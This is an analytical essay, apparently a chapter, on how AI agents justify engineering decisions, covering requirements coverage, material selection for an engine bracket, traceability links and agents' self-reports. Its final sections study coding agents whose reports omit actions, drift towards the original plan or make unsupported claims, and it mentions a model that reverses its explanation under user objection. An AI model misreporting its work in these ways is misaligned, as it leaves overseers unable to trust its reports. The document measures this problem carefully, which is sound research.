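Agents can also lose requirements after the analysis is finished. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Conceptual Systems Engineering and Design*, Massoudi and Fuge (2025) tested whether agents carry all ten requirements in a specification into a concept for a solar-powered water filter. SR-01 requires at least 10 litres of drinkable water per hour, SR-02 the removal of 99.99% of bacteria, viruses and microplastics, and SR-05 six hours of operation without sunlight. SR-06 is a good model for the bracket's temperature limit because it specifies a range of −10 to 50 °C, a maximum performance loss of 10% and verification by test or analysis.

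The agents recorded their concept in a Design-State Graph, a structured file in which each node is part of the product, such as the pump. A node contains a physical solution, simulation code with its assumptions, and the numbers of the requirements that the part serves. (*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a separate agent for writing links of this kind.)

Massoudi and Fuge compared a nine-role system with a two-agent system. In the larger system, an extractor agrees the requirements with the client and a supervisor directs the work. A generator proposes several graphs, a coder improves their simulation code, a reflector criticises them, a ranker scores them and a meta-reviewer picks the best. An orchestrator and its workers look up information when another agent needs it. The smaller system has only a generator and a reflector, which take turns. Both systems received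 the finished specification, so the experiment did not test how well requirements are extracted.

Each system ran with Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, at three levels of randomness and five times per setting, which makes 60 runs. The table gives each system's range of averages across the six settings, except for completed runs, which are totals.

| Measure | Nine roles | Two agents |
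|---|---|---|
| Files that software can read | 100% | 100% |
| Parts with a physical solution | 100% | 100% |
| Requirements covered | 0–20% | 0–0.4% |
| Simulation scripts that run | 1–49% | 4–100% |
| Runs that the model marked complete | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Parts in the final graph | 3–6 | 1–6 |
| Time per run | 225–729 seconds | 39–1,391 seconds |

Coverage is the share of the ten requirements whose numbers appear in at least one node's list. It reached 20% in one of the twelve settings and was zero in nine. The count requires exact matches, so "SR01" does not count as "SR-01". Massoudi and Fuge found such variants when they checked the runs by hand, along with many nodes that had no requirement numbers. The code comments in the best nine-role graph mentioned six of the ten requirements, and those in the best two-agent graph mentioned one. The 20% figure therefore understates what the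 best design considered, but even that design left out important requirements.

The other measures can look excellent even when coverage is zero. With DeepSeek R1 at the lowest randomness setting, all five two-agent runs finished in about 39 seconds. Every file was readable, every part had a physical solution, and all the code ran. But the graph had only one part and covered no requirements.

Justifications written part by part would have the same gap. The best nine-role graph uses a ceramic filter with 0.2-micrometre pores. An agent could truthfully justify the filter by saying that it stops 1-micrometre plastic particles. Many viruses are smaller than the pores, but the graph omits SR-02, so nothing would prompt the agent to mention them. The graph's 12-volt, 10-amp-hour battery stores 120 watt-hours, exactly what the 20-watt pump uses in six hours. The agent could truthfully say that the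 battery is sized for the pump, but six hours of pumping would leave no energy for the sensors and the controller.

The agent should therefore go through the list of requirements rather than the list of parts. For each requirement, it should name the part that meets it and the evidence, or say that no part meets it yet. Ordinary software can then find the gaps, but it can't judge whether the entries are correct. For example, if the agent listed the ceramic filter as meeting SR-02, the reported coverage would rise even though the filter lets viruses through.

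Both models date from around the start of 2025, and current ones would probably handle the numbering and the code much better. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, a newer test in software, still found a gap between form and content. Its Sdlicit agents ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and produced about 87 cross-references per project. All pointed to items that existed, because the system rejects decision records with invalid references and tries again. Yet later documents took up the content of only 54% of the requirements on average, judging by shared words and topics. That measure can miss a paraphrase, so the real figure may be higher. The researchers had also switched off the agent that questions the engineer, because nobody was there to answer it.

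### Explanations of links between documents

A trace link records that two items in a project are related, such as a requirement and the discussion that led to it. In their second study, Dąbrowski and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 could find and explain such links in the development of Rust, a programming language. They used nine project goals, the matching lists of work and 80,642 chat messages. For each goal or list, the model had to pick the five most relevant passages from the chat and explain the connection. The researchers judged 53–91% of the links valid, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of link.

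Members of the research team, not a model judge, then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether the explanation described the relationship accurately) and evidence grounding (whether the linked texts supported the explanation). A second author independently rechecked a random 10% and agreed substantially with the first ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Average scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.35.

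These are good scores, but the team rated only explanations of links it had already found valid. In the worst setting, nearly half of the proposed links were invalid, and the team did not rate their explanations. If those explanations were just as convincing, an engineer could not use them to tell valid links from invalid ones. In the pilot study, plausible-looking links often needed checking against the surrounding discussion. The ratings also cannot show which links the models missed, whether a second run would give the same answer, or whether the model chose the passage because of the stated evidence.

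An exchange in Vogelsang's column illustrates the last problem. A language model explained why two texts about error handling were linked. When the user objected that the second text described a different component, the model apologised and explained why there was no link. Vogelsang presents this as an advantage because users can correct the model, but correction only helps if the user is right. The model can also influence the user, as in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024), where participants moved towards the model's verdict after reading its explanation.

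### Inferring intent and recognising absurd designs

Some requirements never appear in a brief because an experienced engineer would take them for granted. To find them, an agent has to work out what a design is for. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with 20 questions about product design. They asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer, because engineers need reliable tools. Wrong answers scored 0, answers at a junior engineer's level scored 0.5, and answers at a senior engineer's level scored 1.

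GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models overall, scored 0.88 on explaining the rationale for design choices and on judging whether a system suited its use. It scored 0.63 on identifying a product's purpose and on weighing trade-offs, but only 0.38 on recognising absurd designs, such as a machine with a far too powerful motor. On that last task, a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 0.63, and the other two models scored 0.25. The models tended to elaborate on a bad idea when the correct answer was simply "no".

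The test has twenty questions across five skills, or only about four per skill, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.38 is roughly two full answers. GPT-4o is also long out of date. The pattern would be worrying if it persisted, because an agent that explains sensible choices well but rarely notices absurd ones will write good justifications for both.

The newer models that Shefa and colleagues tested show a small sign of this. Their reviewers had judged one of the 13 requirements unnecessary. Without the checklist, Opus 5 missed it in 98 of 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it in 60. With the checklist, both models found it every time, but GPT-5.6 Sol typically also flagged two-thirds of the necessary requirements as unnecessary.

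It may help to ask the agent what would go wrong if the client deleted the requirement, rather than why it's there. For the bracket's temperature limit, the agent can say specifically that the bracket could bend and let the cable touch the pipe. If the agent can't name a failure, the engineer should ask the client whether the requirement is needed.

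## Justifying a material choice

Once the bracket has its requirements, an agent can choose a material for it. Engineers commonly use a method associated with Michael Ashby, a materials scientist at Cambridge, which starts by turning the requirements into four statements:

- The function is what the part does. The bracket is a beam, with one end fixed to the engine and a cable hanging from the other.
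- The constraints are conditions that every acceptable design must meet. The bracket must be stiff enough, and it must not bend permanently when hot.
- The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise. Suppose that here it is weight.
- The free variables are what the designer can still change, in this case the material and the thickness of the bar.

Screening then removes materials that fail a constraint, and ranking orders the rest by the objective. Finally, the designer reads about the leading candidates, because a table of properties won't show that an alloy is hard to weld or takes six months to arrive. A justification needs to cover all of these steps, since an error in any of them can lead to the wrong material. For example, an agent that leaves heat out of the constraints can rank the candidates correctly and still recommend one that fails.

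### An index for light, stiff beams

To rank materials by the weight of the bar, the designer needs a single number that combines stiffness and density, because a stiffer material allows a thinner bar.

Take a bar of length L with a square cross-section of area A. One end is fixed, and a force F pushes the other end down by a distance δ. Standard beam theory gives the bar's stiffness S as

S = F/δ = 3EI/L³

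Here E is the elastic modulus, which measures how strongly the material resists stretching, and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a square, I = A²/12, so

S = EA²/(4L³)

The requirements fix S and L, but the designer can choose A. The area that gives exactly the required stiffness is

A = 2√(SL³/E)

The mass m is area times length times density ρ:

m = ALρ = 2√(SL⁵) × ρ/√E

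Only ρ/√E depends on the material. The lightest bar is therefore the one whose material has the highest value of

M = √E/ρ

The index uses the square root of E because bending stiffness grows with the square of the area, so a slightly thicker bar can make up for a light material's low modulus. A rod's stiffness in tension grows only in proportion to its area, so its index is E/ρ. Common aluminium, titanium and steel alloys score almost the same on that index. If a clamp fixed the thickness of the bracket, its stiffness would depend on E alone and steel would be the stiffest of the three. An agent that ranks materials should therefore state which index it used and what it assumed the designer could change.

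### The bracket at 300 °C

Suppose a layout change moves the bracket closer to the exhaust pipe and raises its temperature limit from 230 to 300 °C. The bracket is 100 millimetres long, and its free end may deflect downward by at most 1 millimetre under its load of 50 newtons. The stress in the bracket must also stay below two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which a metal starts to bend permanently.

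The candidates are aluminium 7075, the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V and the stainless steel 17-4PH. The room-temperature properties below are typical handbook values. The 300 °C values are rounded estimates because the properties vary with heat treatment and time at temperature, so a real project would need the supplier's data.

| | Aluminium 7075 | Ti-6Al-4V | 17-4PH steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (g/cm³) | 2.81 | 4.43 | 7.8 |
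| Modulus at 20 °C (GPa) | 72 | 114 | 197 |
| Index at 20 °C | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Modulus at 300 °C (GPa) | 48 | 95 | 177 |
| Index at 300 °C | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Mass of a bar that is just stiff enough at 300 °C (g) | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| Stress in that bar (MPa) | 58 | 97 | 154 |
| Yield strength at 20 °C (MPa) | 500 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Yield strength at 300 °C (MPa) | 50 | 600 | 800 |

Aluminium ranks first on the index at both temperatures, although its lead shrinks at the higher one. It fails the strength constraint there, because its bar would carry 58 megapascals and two-thirds of its yield strength is only 33. The alloy gets its strength from tiny particles that form during a heat treatment at about 120 °C. At 300 °C these particles grow coarse and lose most of their effect.

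An agent that took the yield strength from an ordinary data sheet would compare 58 with 333 megapascals and recommend aluminium. The data sheet would be genuine and the arithmetic correct, so the only sign of the mistake would be a temperature next to the yield strength, if the agent had copied it.

Thickness is a free variable, so a designer could also keep aluminium as the material by making the bar thicker. To bring the stress down to 33 megapascals, the bar would have to be about 9.7 millimetres thick instead of 8. It would then weigh 26 grams, as much as the steel one. Titanium is the lightest choice at 20 grams.

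The last step of the method is still needed. The requirement allows at most 1 millimetre of permanent bending after 2,000 hours, but a short strength test doesn't measure creep, the slow deformation that can occur in metals under a steady load at stresses well below the yield strength. 17-4PH steel can also become brittle over long periods near 300 °C.

### Two justifications for titanium

A good justification for the bracket could read:

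> I chose a square Ti-6Al-4V bar that is 6.8 mm thick and weighs 20 g. The bar must deflect elastically by at most 1 mm under 50 N at 300 °C and be as light as possible, so I ranked materials by √E/ρ, using their moduli at 300 °C. Aluminium 7075 ranked first, but I rejected it because its stress would be 58 MPa and its limit at that temperature is 33 MPa. An aluminium bar thick enough to pass would weigh 26 g. I rejected 17-4PH steel because it would also weigh 26 g. I assumed that the load is steady, that there is no vibration, and that saving 6 g is worth the price of titanium. I have not yet checked creep over 2,000 hours. Below about 150 °C, aluminium would be the better choice.

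A plausible but empty one could read:

> We selected Ti-6Al-4V because titanium has an excellent strength-to-weight ratio, performs well at high temperatures and resists corrosion, which makes it ideal for demanding engine environments.

Everything the empty version says about titanium is true, and a reviewer can confirm it in a minute. But it would fit almost any titanium part on any engine, because it doesn't mention the bracket's load, its temperature or another material. Its main reason is also irrelevant, because the titanium bar's thickness is set by stiffness, and the bar uses only about a sixth of the metal's strength when hot.

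The longer version lets a reviewer repeat the calculation, look up each property and question the assumptions. An engineer who knows that the engine shakes can object to "no vibration", and a buyer can object to the price. If the agent had given aluminium's index as 3.0, the reviewer could see that it had used a room-temperature modulus. Someone could also test the prediction in the longer version's last sentence by lowering the temperature and running the agent again.

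Both texts recommend the same metal, so a reviewer can learn little about the quality of the reasons from a correct choice. Yet most studies of language models and material selection measure only the choice.

### Comparing models with experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection* (Grandi, Jain et al., 2024), the main early study, surveyed 136 professionals with experience of choosing materials. It covered four designs: a kitchen utensil grip, a sports helmet, a spacecraft component and an underwater component. The survey paired each design with each of four requirements (light, strong, heat resistant and corrosion resistant), making 16 scenarios. For each scenario, the professionals scored nine families of material, from steel to wood, between 0 (unsatisfactory) and 10 (excellent), giving 10,544 scores in all.

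Three models then scored the same materials: GPT-4, the open model Mixtral, and MechGPT, a small model with extra training on the mechanics of materials. The researchers compared four ways of asking for the scores. The error is the average distance between a model's score and each expert's score. The z-score is the model's score minus the experts' average, divided by the experts' standard deviation, so a positive value means the model scored the material higher than the experts did on average.

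| Method | What the model had to do | Error, GPT-4 | Error, average of three models | z-score, average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Score one material, with no examples | 2.95 | 3.07 | 0.45 |
| Few-shot | The same, after two worked examples | 3.12 | 3.21 | 0.52 |
| Parallel | Score all nine materials at once | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.11 |
| Chain of thought | Describe how a material would perform, then score it | 3.48 | 3.37 | 0.56 |

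Parallel prompting did best on both averages, but its low z-score is partly an accident. MechGPT gave many zeros, which offset the high scores from the other two models.

Having GPT-4 write out its reasons first made its scores less like the experts' and raised the running time from 3 minutes to 57. Grandi and colleagues suggest that the written reasons might still help a designer, but they did not evaluate them.

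They read the errors of about 3 as meaning that the models scored materials 3 points above the experts, but the errors don't show whether a score was too high or too low. The z-scores suggest a smaller bias. With a standard deviation of about 3 points, a z-score of 0.45 is an overestimate of a little over one point.

Grandi and colleagues identified two failure modes, this generosity and too little variation in scores between scenarios. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 almost regardless of the design, and GPT-4 mostly gave a 7 to thermosets, which are plastics that set permanently when they cure. These models were scoring the material's reputation more than its fit to the part, which is the same fault as in the empty justification. Some individual errors were much larger. GPT-4 scored rubber-like elastomers 6.2 points too high for a lightweight utensil grip, and steel 4.6 points too low for a lightweight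 helmet.

### Search, model size and reasoning

GPT-4 could not look anything up, so the same group at Autodesk and Carnegie Mellon University next built an agent that could search Wikipedia. *Evaluating the Role of Model Size in Agentic AI* (Ying, Grandi and colleagues, 2025) compared this agent with the four earlier methods, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

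On z-scores, the agent was significantly closer to the experts than zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting were, and about level with parallel prompting, but on error it was significantly worse than all four. The agent's scores varied even more than the experts' did, and errors above and below the average cancel out in a z-score. For someone choosing a single material, error is the more relevant measure, because a score 4 points too high for one part doesn't make up for a score 4 points too low for another.

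Model size had no significant effect on either measure. The 72-billion-parameter model with parallel prompting had the lowest error, and the 3-billion-parameter model came close. Ying and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In the agent's logs, many search queries copied the patterns in its instructions, such as "properties of" followed by the material, and some results were repeated or irrelevant. Even with access to search, the agent looked mainly at weight and strength and neglected heat when it assessed composites for a lightweight spacecraft component.

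The experiment also accepted only a single whole number as an answer, without reasons. The 14-billion-parameter model often added its justification, and the program discarded 94.4% of its responses, even after up to five attempts at each question. The program discarded 34.7% of responses from the 72-billion model, which wrote its reasons as comments in its code, and none from the 3- and 7-billion models. The rule is reasonable for collecting scores, but it shows how easily a system that accepts only a number can discard the explanation.

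*Aligning Agents With Experts in Material Selection* (Ying, Grandi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with models that reason before they answer, again found that parallel prompting worked well. It came closer to the experts than it had with the earlier models, while the agent did worse. Ying and colleagues report that reasoning used more text and may have narrowed the differences between model sizes and between prompting methods.

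Parallel prompting may do well because it puts the alternatives side by side, as a designer does when ranking them. If so, asking an agent to compare candidates would improve the choice as well as the justification. None of these experiments isolates that effect, and GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 are far behind current models.

### When the experts disagree

All of these studies treat the experts' scores as correct, but the experts disagreed widely. Every material's scores in the survey ranged from 0 to 10. *Material Selection Using Large Language Models* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the survey, found that GPT-4's average score was within one standard deviation of the experts' average for every material except titanium. This test is easy to pass, because the standard deviation was about 3 points and the accepted range therefore covers about six points of a ten-point scale.

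The disagreement also limits how low the error can go. If the experts' scores for a material in one scenario follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, a model that always gives their exact average will still have an error of about 2. An error of 3 is then only about 1 above the minimum.

Some of the scores formed two separate clusters, which also makes average error misleading. Suppose half the experts give steel a 9 for an underwater component, because they imagine a fitting on a ship, and half give it a 1, because they imagine something a diver carries. A model then has an average error of 4 whether it answers 9, 1 or 5, even though no expert gave a 5. Average error therefore can't distinguish an answer that fits one of the two situations from an answer that fits neither.

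Jain and colleagues attribute the spread in experts' answers to questions that gave too little context for agreement. For example, titanium and composites probably did better because the survey did not mention cost. A justification addresses this problem by stating the assumptions behind a choice, so two engineers who disagree about steel can discover that one of them was considering it for a ship.

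Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), a physics study, ten experts compared pairs of crystal structures using the same images. On average, two experts gave the same answer on 86.5% of the 200 comparisons. Researchers who first measure how often experts agree with each other can tell whether a model's disagreement with an expert is unusual.

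Other work replaces the experts with a stronger model. *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment* (2026) trains small models to prefer an "informed judgment", which follows expert rules and cites evidence, over a "blind guess" based only on how people usually write about a material. The two titanium justifications differ in much the same way. However, the paper's accuracy measure compares the small models' scores with those of larger models such as GPT-5, so a small model can do well on it by repeating a larger model's mistakes.

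Agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence that a choice is justified. It has some value when the choice depends on taste or experience, such as how a utensil grip should feel. For the bracket, a reviewer has better evidence in the calculation at 300 °C, which would count against aluminium even if nine of ten engineers chose it out of habit.

### Property data and page citations

The calculation is only as reliable as its data, and the yield strength of aluminium 7075 varies with the alloy's condition and how it is tested. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026) shows how much a question about a property has to specify. Its test questions give the composition, the processing history, the state of the specimen and how the measurement is defined. For the bracket, the agent would need the yield strength of 7075 in a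 particular heat-treated condition, after 2,000 hours at 300 °C, measured while hot.

Temperature-dependent databases can supply an alloy's strength at high temperature. MMPDS, a standard handbook of aerospace metals, has curves that show how much of its room-temperature strength an alloy keeps at each temperature, often for several exposure times. It also separates typical values from conservative ones that nearly all of the metal will exceed. An agent that cites a particular curve tells the reviewer exactly where to look. If the database holds only room-temperature values, the agent should say so and leave the high-temperature strength unspecified.

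*From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a materials science and chemistry hackathon, describes a project called MaterialMind that adds page citations to a ranking. The system searches technical documents for passages that match the user's constraints, and a language model extracts candidate materials from them. The system scores each material on performance, stability, cost and availability, and adds up the weighted scores as in a QOC table. The engineer sets each weight between 0 and 100%. Unlike the weights in the QOC example, these don't have to add up to 100%, so the total score can reach 400. Readers therefore need to know the weights to interpret a total such as 250.

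Adding up scores also lets a material's strengths make up for a fatal weakness. For example, with invented scores and every weight at 100%, aluminium might get 90 for performance, 5 for stability at 300 °C, 90 for cost and 95 for availability, while titanium gets 80, 90, 30 and 60. Aluminium wins by 280 to 260, although it is too unstable at 300 °C to do the job. Unsuitable materials therefore have to be ruled out before the scores are added, and in MaterialMind this depends on the language model following the constraints in its prompt. The developers call the workflow auditable and defensible, but they report no tests of its recommendations.

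Another project in the same report, VERA, handles constraints more safely. It checks laboratory test results against strength standards for plastics. Fixed rules decide whether a sample passes, and a language model explains the decision but can't change it. The model also helps match the columns of the laboratory's file and convert the units, so an error there could still affect the result. A similar rule for the bracket could reject any material in which the stress would exceed two-thirds of the yield strength at the stated temperature.

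*Utilizing an AI material database for sustainable material selection* (Krishnamoorthy and Jagannath, 2026) evaluates a tool at Volvo Trucks that searches about 950 internal documents, among other sources, and cites what it finds. Seven engineers tried it on parts such as a crash shield, a coolant hose and a steering line. The tool was good at retrieving mechanical properties from the company's own standards, and its comparison tables were useful. But it sometimes gave wrong values even when it referred to a known standard, and the names of its sources were often too unclear to check. It cited the wrong standard for the steering parts, which are critical to safety.

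For the crash shield, the tool gave different values for the existing aluminium alloy's properties in different sessions. This is a serious fault in a comparison, because how good each alternative looks then depends on the session. The engineers often recognised wrong values from experience, but Krishnamoorthy and Jagannath also found that the tool seemed more valuable to engineers without a strong background in materials, who are probably the least able to notice such errors. The engineers' impressions show that a citation is only useful if someone can open it and find the number there, though with only seven people, they can't show how often the tool was wrong.

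Even a perfect citation establishes only that a source gives a yield strength of 600 megapascals for hot titanium. The supplier's bar may not match the samples in the source. Creep may be what limits the bracket's life, in which case yield strength was the wrong property to check. A fourth alloy that the agent never considered might be better than all three candidates. The agent may also have chosen titanium before it looked up the number.

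### Choosing materials for a product's whole life

The choice also depends on the objective. Titanium takes several times as much energy to produce per kilogram as stainless steel. If the client wanted the bracket that took the least energy to produce, steel would be the better choice despite weighing 6 grams more. On an aircraft, the lighter titanium bracket might save enough fuel to make up for the extra production energy.

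*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Sustainable Design Concept Generation* (Jiang and Han, 2025) divides such questions among four agents, one each for material, production, use and end of life. Each agent works through a list of prompts and passes its answers to the next agent. The material agent's prompts cover where a material comes from, whether it is toxic or recyclable, and how many different materials the product contains. The resulting specification gives ideas and justifications for each component at all four stages.

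This hand-over passes reasons from agent to agent, whereas LLM-IDA's had no place for them. If the end-of-life agent receives the reason for a plastic casing along with the name of the plastic, it can consider that reason when it plans for recycling.

Jiang and Han demonstrated the system on a hair dryer, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every agent. They write that the step-by-step reasoning creates an auditable trail for each design decision. The trail records what the agents wrote, but the agents took their facts from the model's training and had no live materials database. To check a statement that a plastic is recyclable, a reviewer would need a source and probably the country where it applies. Jiang and Han did not test the specifications with designers, and they name user studies and live data as future work.

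The agents also run in one direction, so the material agent has already finished when the end-of-life agent finds, for example, that nobody can separate the casing from its metal insert. The later agent can plan around the problem or mention it, but it can't reopen the choice, and the original justification stays in the specification unchanged. Jiang and Han recognise that real design is less linear and suggest letting the agents send feedback in both directions. The material agent would then have to revise its reasons along with its choice. Otherwise, the specification would justify a material that the product no longer uses.

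## Traceability: linking decisions to requirements and records

An agent that revises a choice also has to find everything that depended on it. When the bracket's temperature limit rose from 230 to 300 °C, the change affected the material, the bar's thickness and the oven test, but not the length. An engineer can remember these dependencies for one bracket, but an engine has thousands of parts, and several agents may have made the decisions, so the dependencies have to be written down.

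A trace link is a record with a source, a target and usually a type, such as "requirement R-12 constrains decision D-31". For the bracket, a chain of links could look like this:

client's brief, page 2 → R-12: carry 50 N at 300 °C → D-31: titanium bar, 6.8 mm → stress calculation: 97 MPa → oven test

Forward tracing follows the links from a requirement to the decisions, calculations and tests that depend on it. Backward tracing starts from a part or a test result and leads to the requirement behind it. Change-impact analysis is forward tracing from a changed item. The impact set contains every item that can be reached from the changed one by following links forward. Some of those items may need no change, but someone has to check each one. Tracing also exposes gaps. A requirement with no outgoing links probably has no design that meets it, and a part with no incoming links serves no stated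 purpose.

Many tools use "soft links", which lead only to a whole file, so an engineer who learns that the stress report depends on R-12 still has to search the report for the relevant figure. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* calls a link "executable" when software can use it to find and open the exact item at each end, even if different programs made the two files.

### Links made during the work and links recovered afterwards

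An agent can link a decision to requirements and records when it makes the decision, or a program can infer the links later by comparing documents. Software engineers have worked on the second approach, called link recovery, since the 1990s. According to *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026), early methods looked for similar wording in requirements and code, and later ones used neural networks and then language models. The same paper describes an earlier test of how faulty requirements affect recovery, but that test used five handmade programs with at most 25 requirements and 220 lines of code each, so it is a poor guide to projects as large as an engine design.

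Reported success depends on the task, and judging a proposed link is easier than finding every link in a project. *ReqToCode* (2026), which proposes building links into the code, mentions a system that reached 98.87% accuracy in validating links between automotive requirements. *TraceLLM* (2026) found roughly 60–70% of the true links and concludes that people still need to review the results. If a system found 65% of the links, an engineer who changed R-12 would not be told about roughly a third of the items that depend on it. The engineer can reject a false link in a minute but has no sign that a link is missing.

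Recovered links also record similarity between texts rather than dependence, so they can miss the connection between the stress calculation and the exhaust pipe if the calculation never mentions the pipe. A link written during the work can record the dependence directly, although a language model can still fill in a "requirement served" field with a guess.

### RADIANT: links from every phase

RADIANT, the system presented in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* in July 2026, creates traceability links as it works. Its main case is an underwater vehicle from Britain's National Oceanography Centre. Engineers write the requirements by hand in phase 1. In each of the next four phases, one agent drafts a model, another checks it, and a trace agent then links each requirement to the elements it led to. Phase 6 covers checks and later changes.

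Each link stores the location of both ends and a digital fingerprint of the requirement. If an engineer edits the requirement, the fingerprint no longer matches, and ordinary software uses the links to find the affected elements.

The researchers tested the links against a reference they wrote by hand, without a language model. They ran the system ten times with each of three models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3-max and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranges below cover all three. An F1 of 1 is a perfect match.

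| Phase and output | Agreement with the reference (F1) | Links whose target exists | Requirements with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Concepts that the requirements mention | 0.53–0.72 | 100% | At least 98% |
| 3. Modelling language for the vehicle | No score | 100% | At least 98% |
| 4. Model of the vehicle | No score | 100% | At least 98% |
| 5. Behaviour of the safety controller | 1.00 | 73–100% | 67% for DeepSeek and Qwen |

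The perfect score in phase 5 is limited evidence of good traceability. The safety controller switches between four modes, and the researchers wrote a separate requirement for each of its 18 transitions, so each link had one obvious target. A client's sentence about surviving near the exhaust is harder to link because it bears on several decisions. With Sonnet, over a quarter of the phase 5 links also pointed to elements that its controller did not contain, so the list of links described the intended design better than the one the agents had produced.

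The 67% coverage is a more practical problem. The trace agent linked the transitions but not the requirements for variables, constants and modes. One of the controller's constants is a minimum safe distance from obstacles, so an engineer who changed that distance would probably get an empty impact set for the controller.

The researchers tested change impact by changing each of the 18 transition requirements in each of the ten runs, for 180 changes per model. RADIANT identified exactly the right transition every time, for an F1 of 1.00. This result was almost automatic, because the software reads the impact directly from the links, and the links for these transitions already matched the reference perfectly. A change to the top-level architecture requirement spread through phases 2 to 4, as it should, but the researchers didn't score that case. The weaker links in phase 2 suggest that the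 traced impact would contain mistakes.

Six participants also traced one change by hand, which took 35 to 62 minutes. Checking RADIANT's answer took about a minute. The study did not record accuracy for either method, so it shows a large time saving but not whether someone checking the answer for a minute would notice a missing item.

The evidence is also limited because the researchers wrote the reference themselves, and it covers only the underwater vehicle. They also ran RADIANT on a small ground robot with 23 requirements, but had no reference to score it against. In that test, RADIANT at first failed to match concept names that were in lower case or had more than one word. If an engineer edits a generated model by hand, RADIANT does not carry the edit back to the requirements or to the other models.

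### A complete chain from a wrong requirement

One of the underwater vehicle's requirements lets the controller start normal operation only if the nearest fixed obstacle is more than 300 millimetres away. If an engineer had typed 30 instead, every agent would carry the wrong figure forward, and every link would still resolve. RADIANT also runs a formal proof that the controller can't get stuck, but the proof would not catch the error because the system first replaces conditions like this one with yes-or-no variables, which removes the number.

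The beam's load has the same problem. A complete chain could run from the client's brief to the 2-kilonewton requirement, the 9-millimetre wall, the solver's 4.7 millimetres of sag and the report's statement that the beam passes. Every link would be correct even if the machine vibrated and the beam sagged too far.

By tracing backward, a reviewer could quickly find the load and the data sheet it came from, which gives only the weight of the machine at rest. After finding the mistake, the reviewer could trace forward to the wall, the solver run and the report, which all need to be redone. Traceability makes a wrong requirement easier to find and fix, but it does not show that a requirement is right.

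Traceability also does not establish faithfulness. The agent that chose aluminium because the database returned an error for every steel can link its choice to a corrosion requirement and to a real page of corrosion data. A reviewer who follows both links will find what the agent described. The failed queries are in the action log, but no link leads to them.

### How much of the log a self-report covers

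In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the action log agents cover in their self-reports. They used 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mainly Claude Code. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log, and the agent's final message. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the plans and messages into single statements so that each could be sorted into the same six types as the tool calls, such as reading, writing and running commands.

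Their first measure is omission:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

On average, reports left out 90.6% of the agent's actions, so they referred to about one in eleven. Much of this is because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session could cover at most 7% of the actions. For example, "I updated the configuration files" counts as one action however many files the agent changed. The average reflects how little detail a short report contains and is not evidence that agents conceal their work.

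The second measure is how much of the log a reader, here the same small model, could reconstruct from the report alone. The model was told to list the types of action the report implied, leaving out any that merely seemed likely. Its lists had an average F1 of 0.20 against the real logs, and the claim that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log is based on this score. Length also affects the score. A list of four actions, all correct, has an F1 of only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59. An experienced programmer might infer more from the report than the model did.

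Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, so a reviewer can't identify bad runs by looking for sparse reports.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent has done something else:

drift = (share of the report's steps found, in order, in the plan) − (share found, in order, in the log)

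Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads and edits two files but never runs the test, then reports an edit and a test. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three texts, the median drift was zero, and 39% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log. Drift rose as the agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), but part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If the whole plan appears in the log in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so the drift can't be above zero. That restriction loosens as the log departs from the plan. In the sessions with the greatest departures, the median drift was positive, which doesn't follow from the definitions, so some of the effect is probably real, although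 the correlation of 0.55 overstates it.

### A model judge that was too lenient

The researchers also measured how many claims in the reports were unsupported. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and the small model judged most of the rest. To validate the model, the researchers hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
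|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each said "supported", chance alone would produce 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

That is too low to be acceptable by any usual standard. The model also erred towards leniency, accepting 67% of the claims when the hand coding accepted only 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat the model's overall result, that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. The omission figure partly depends on the same model judge. A lenient judge counts too many actions as reported, so the true coverage may be below 9.4%. Plan extraction passed its own check, with an F1 of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75.

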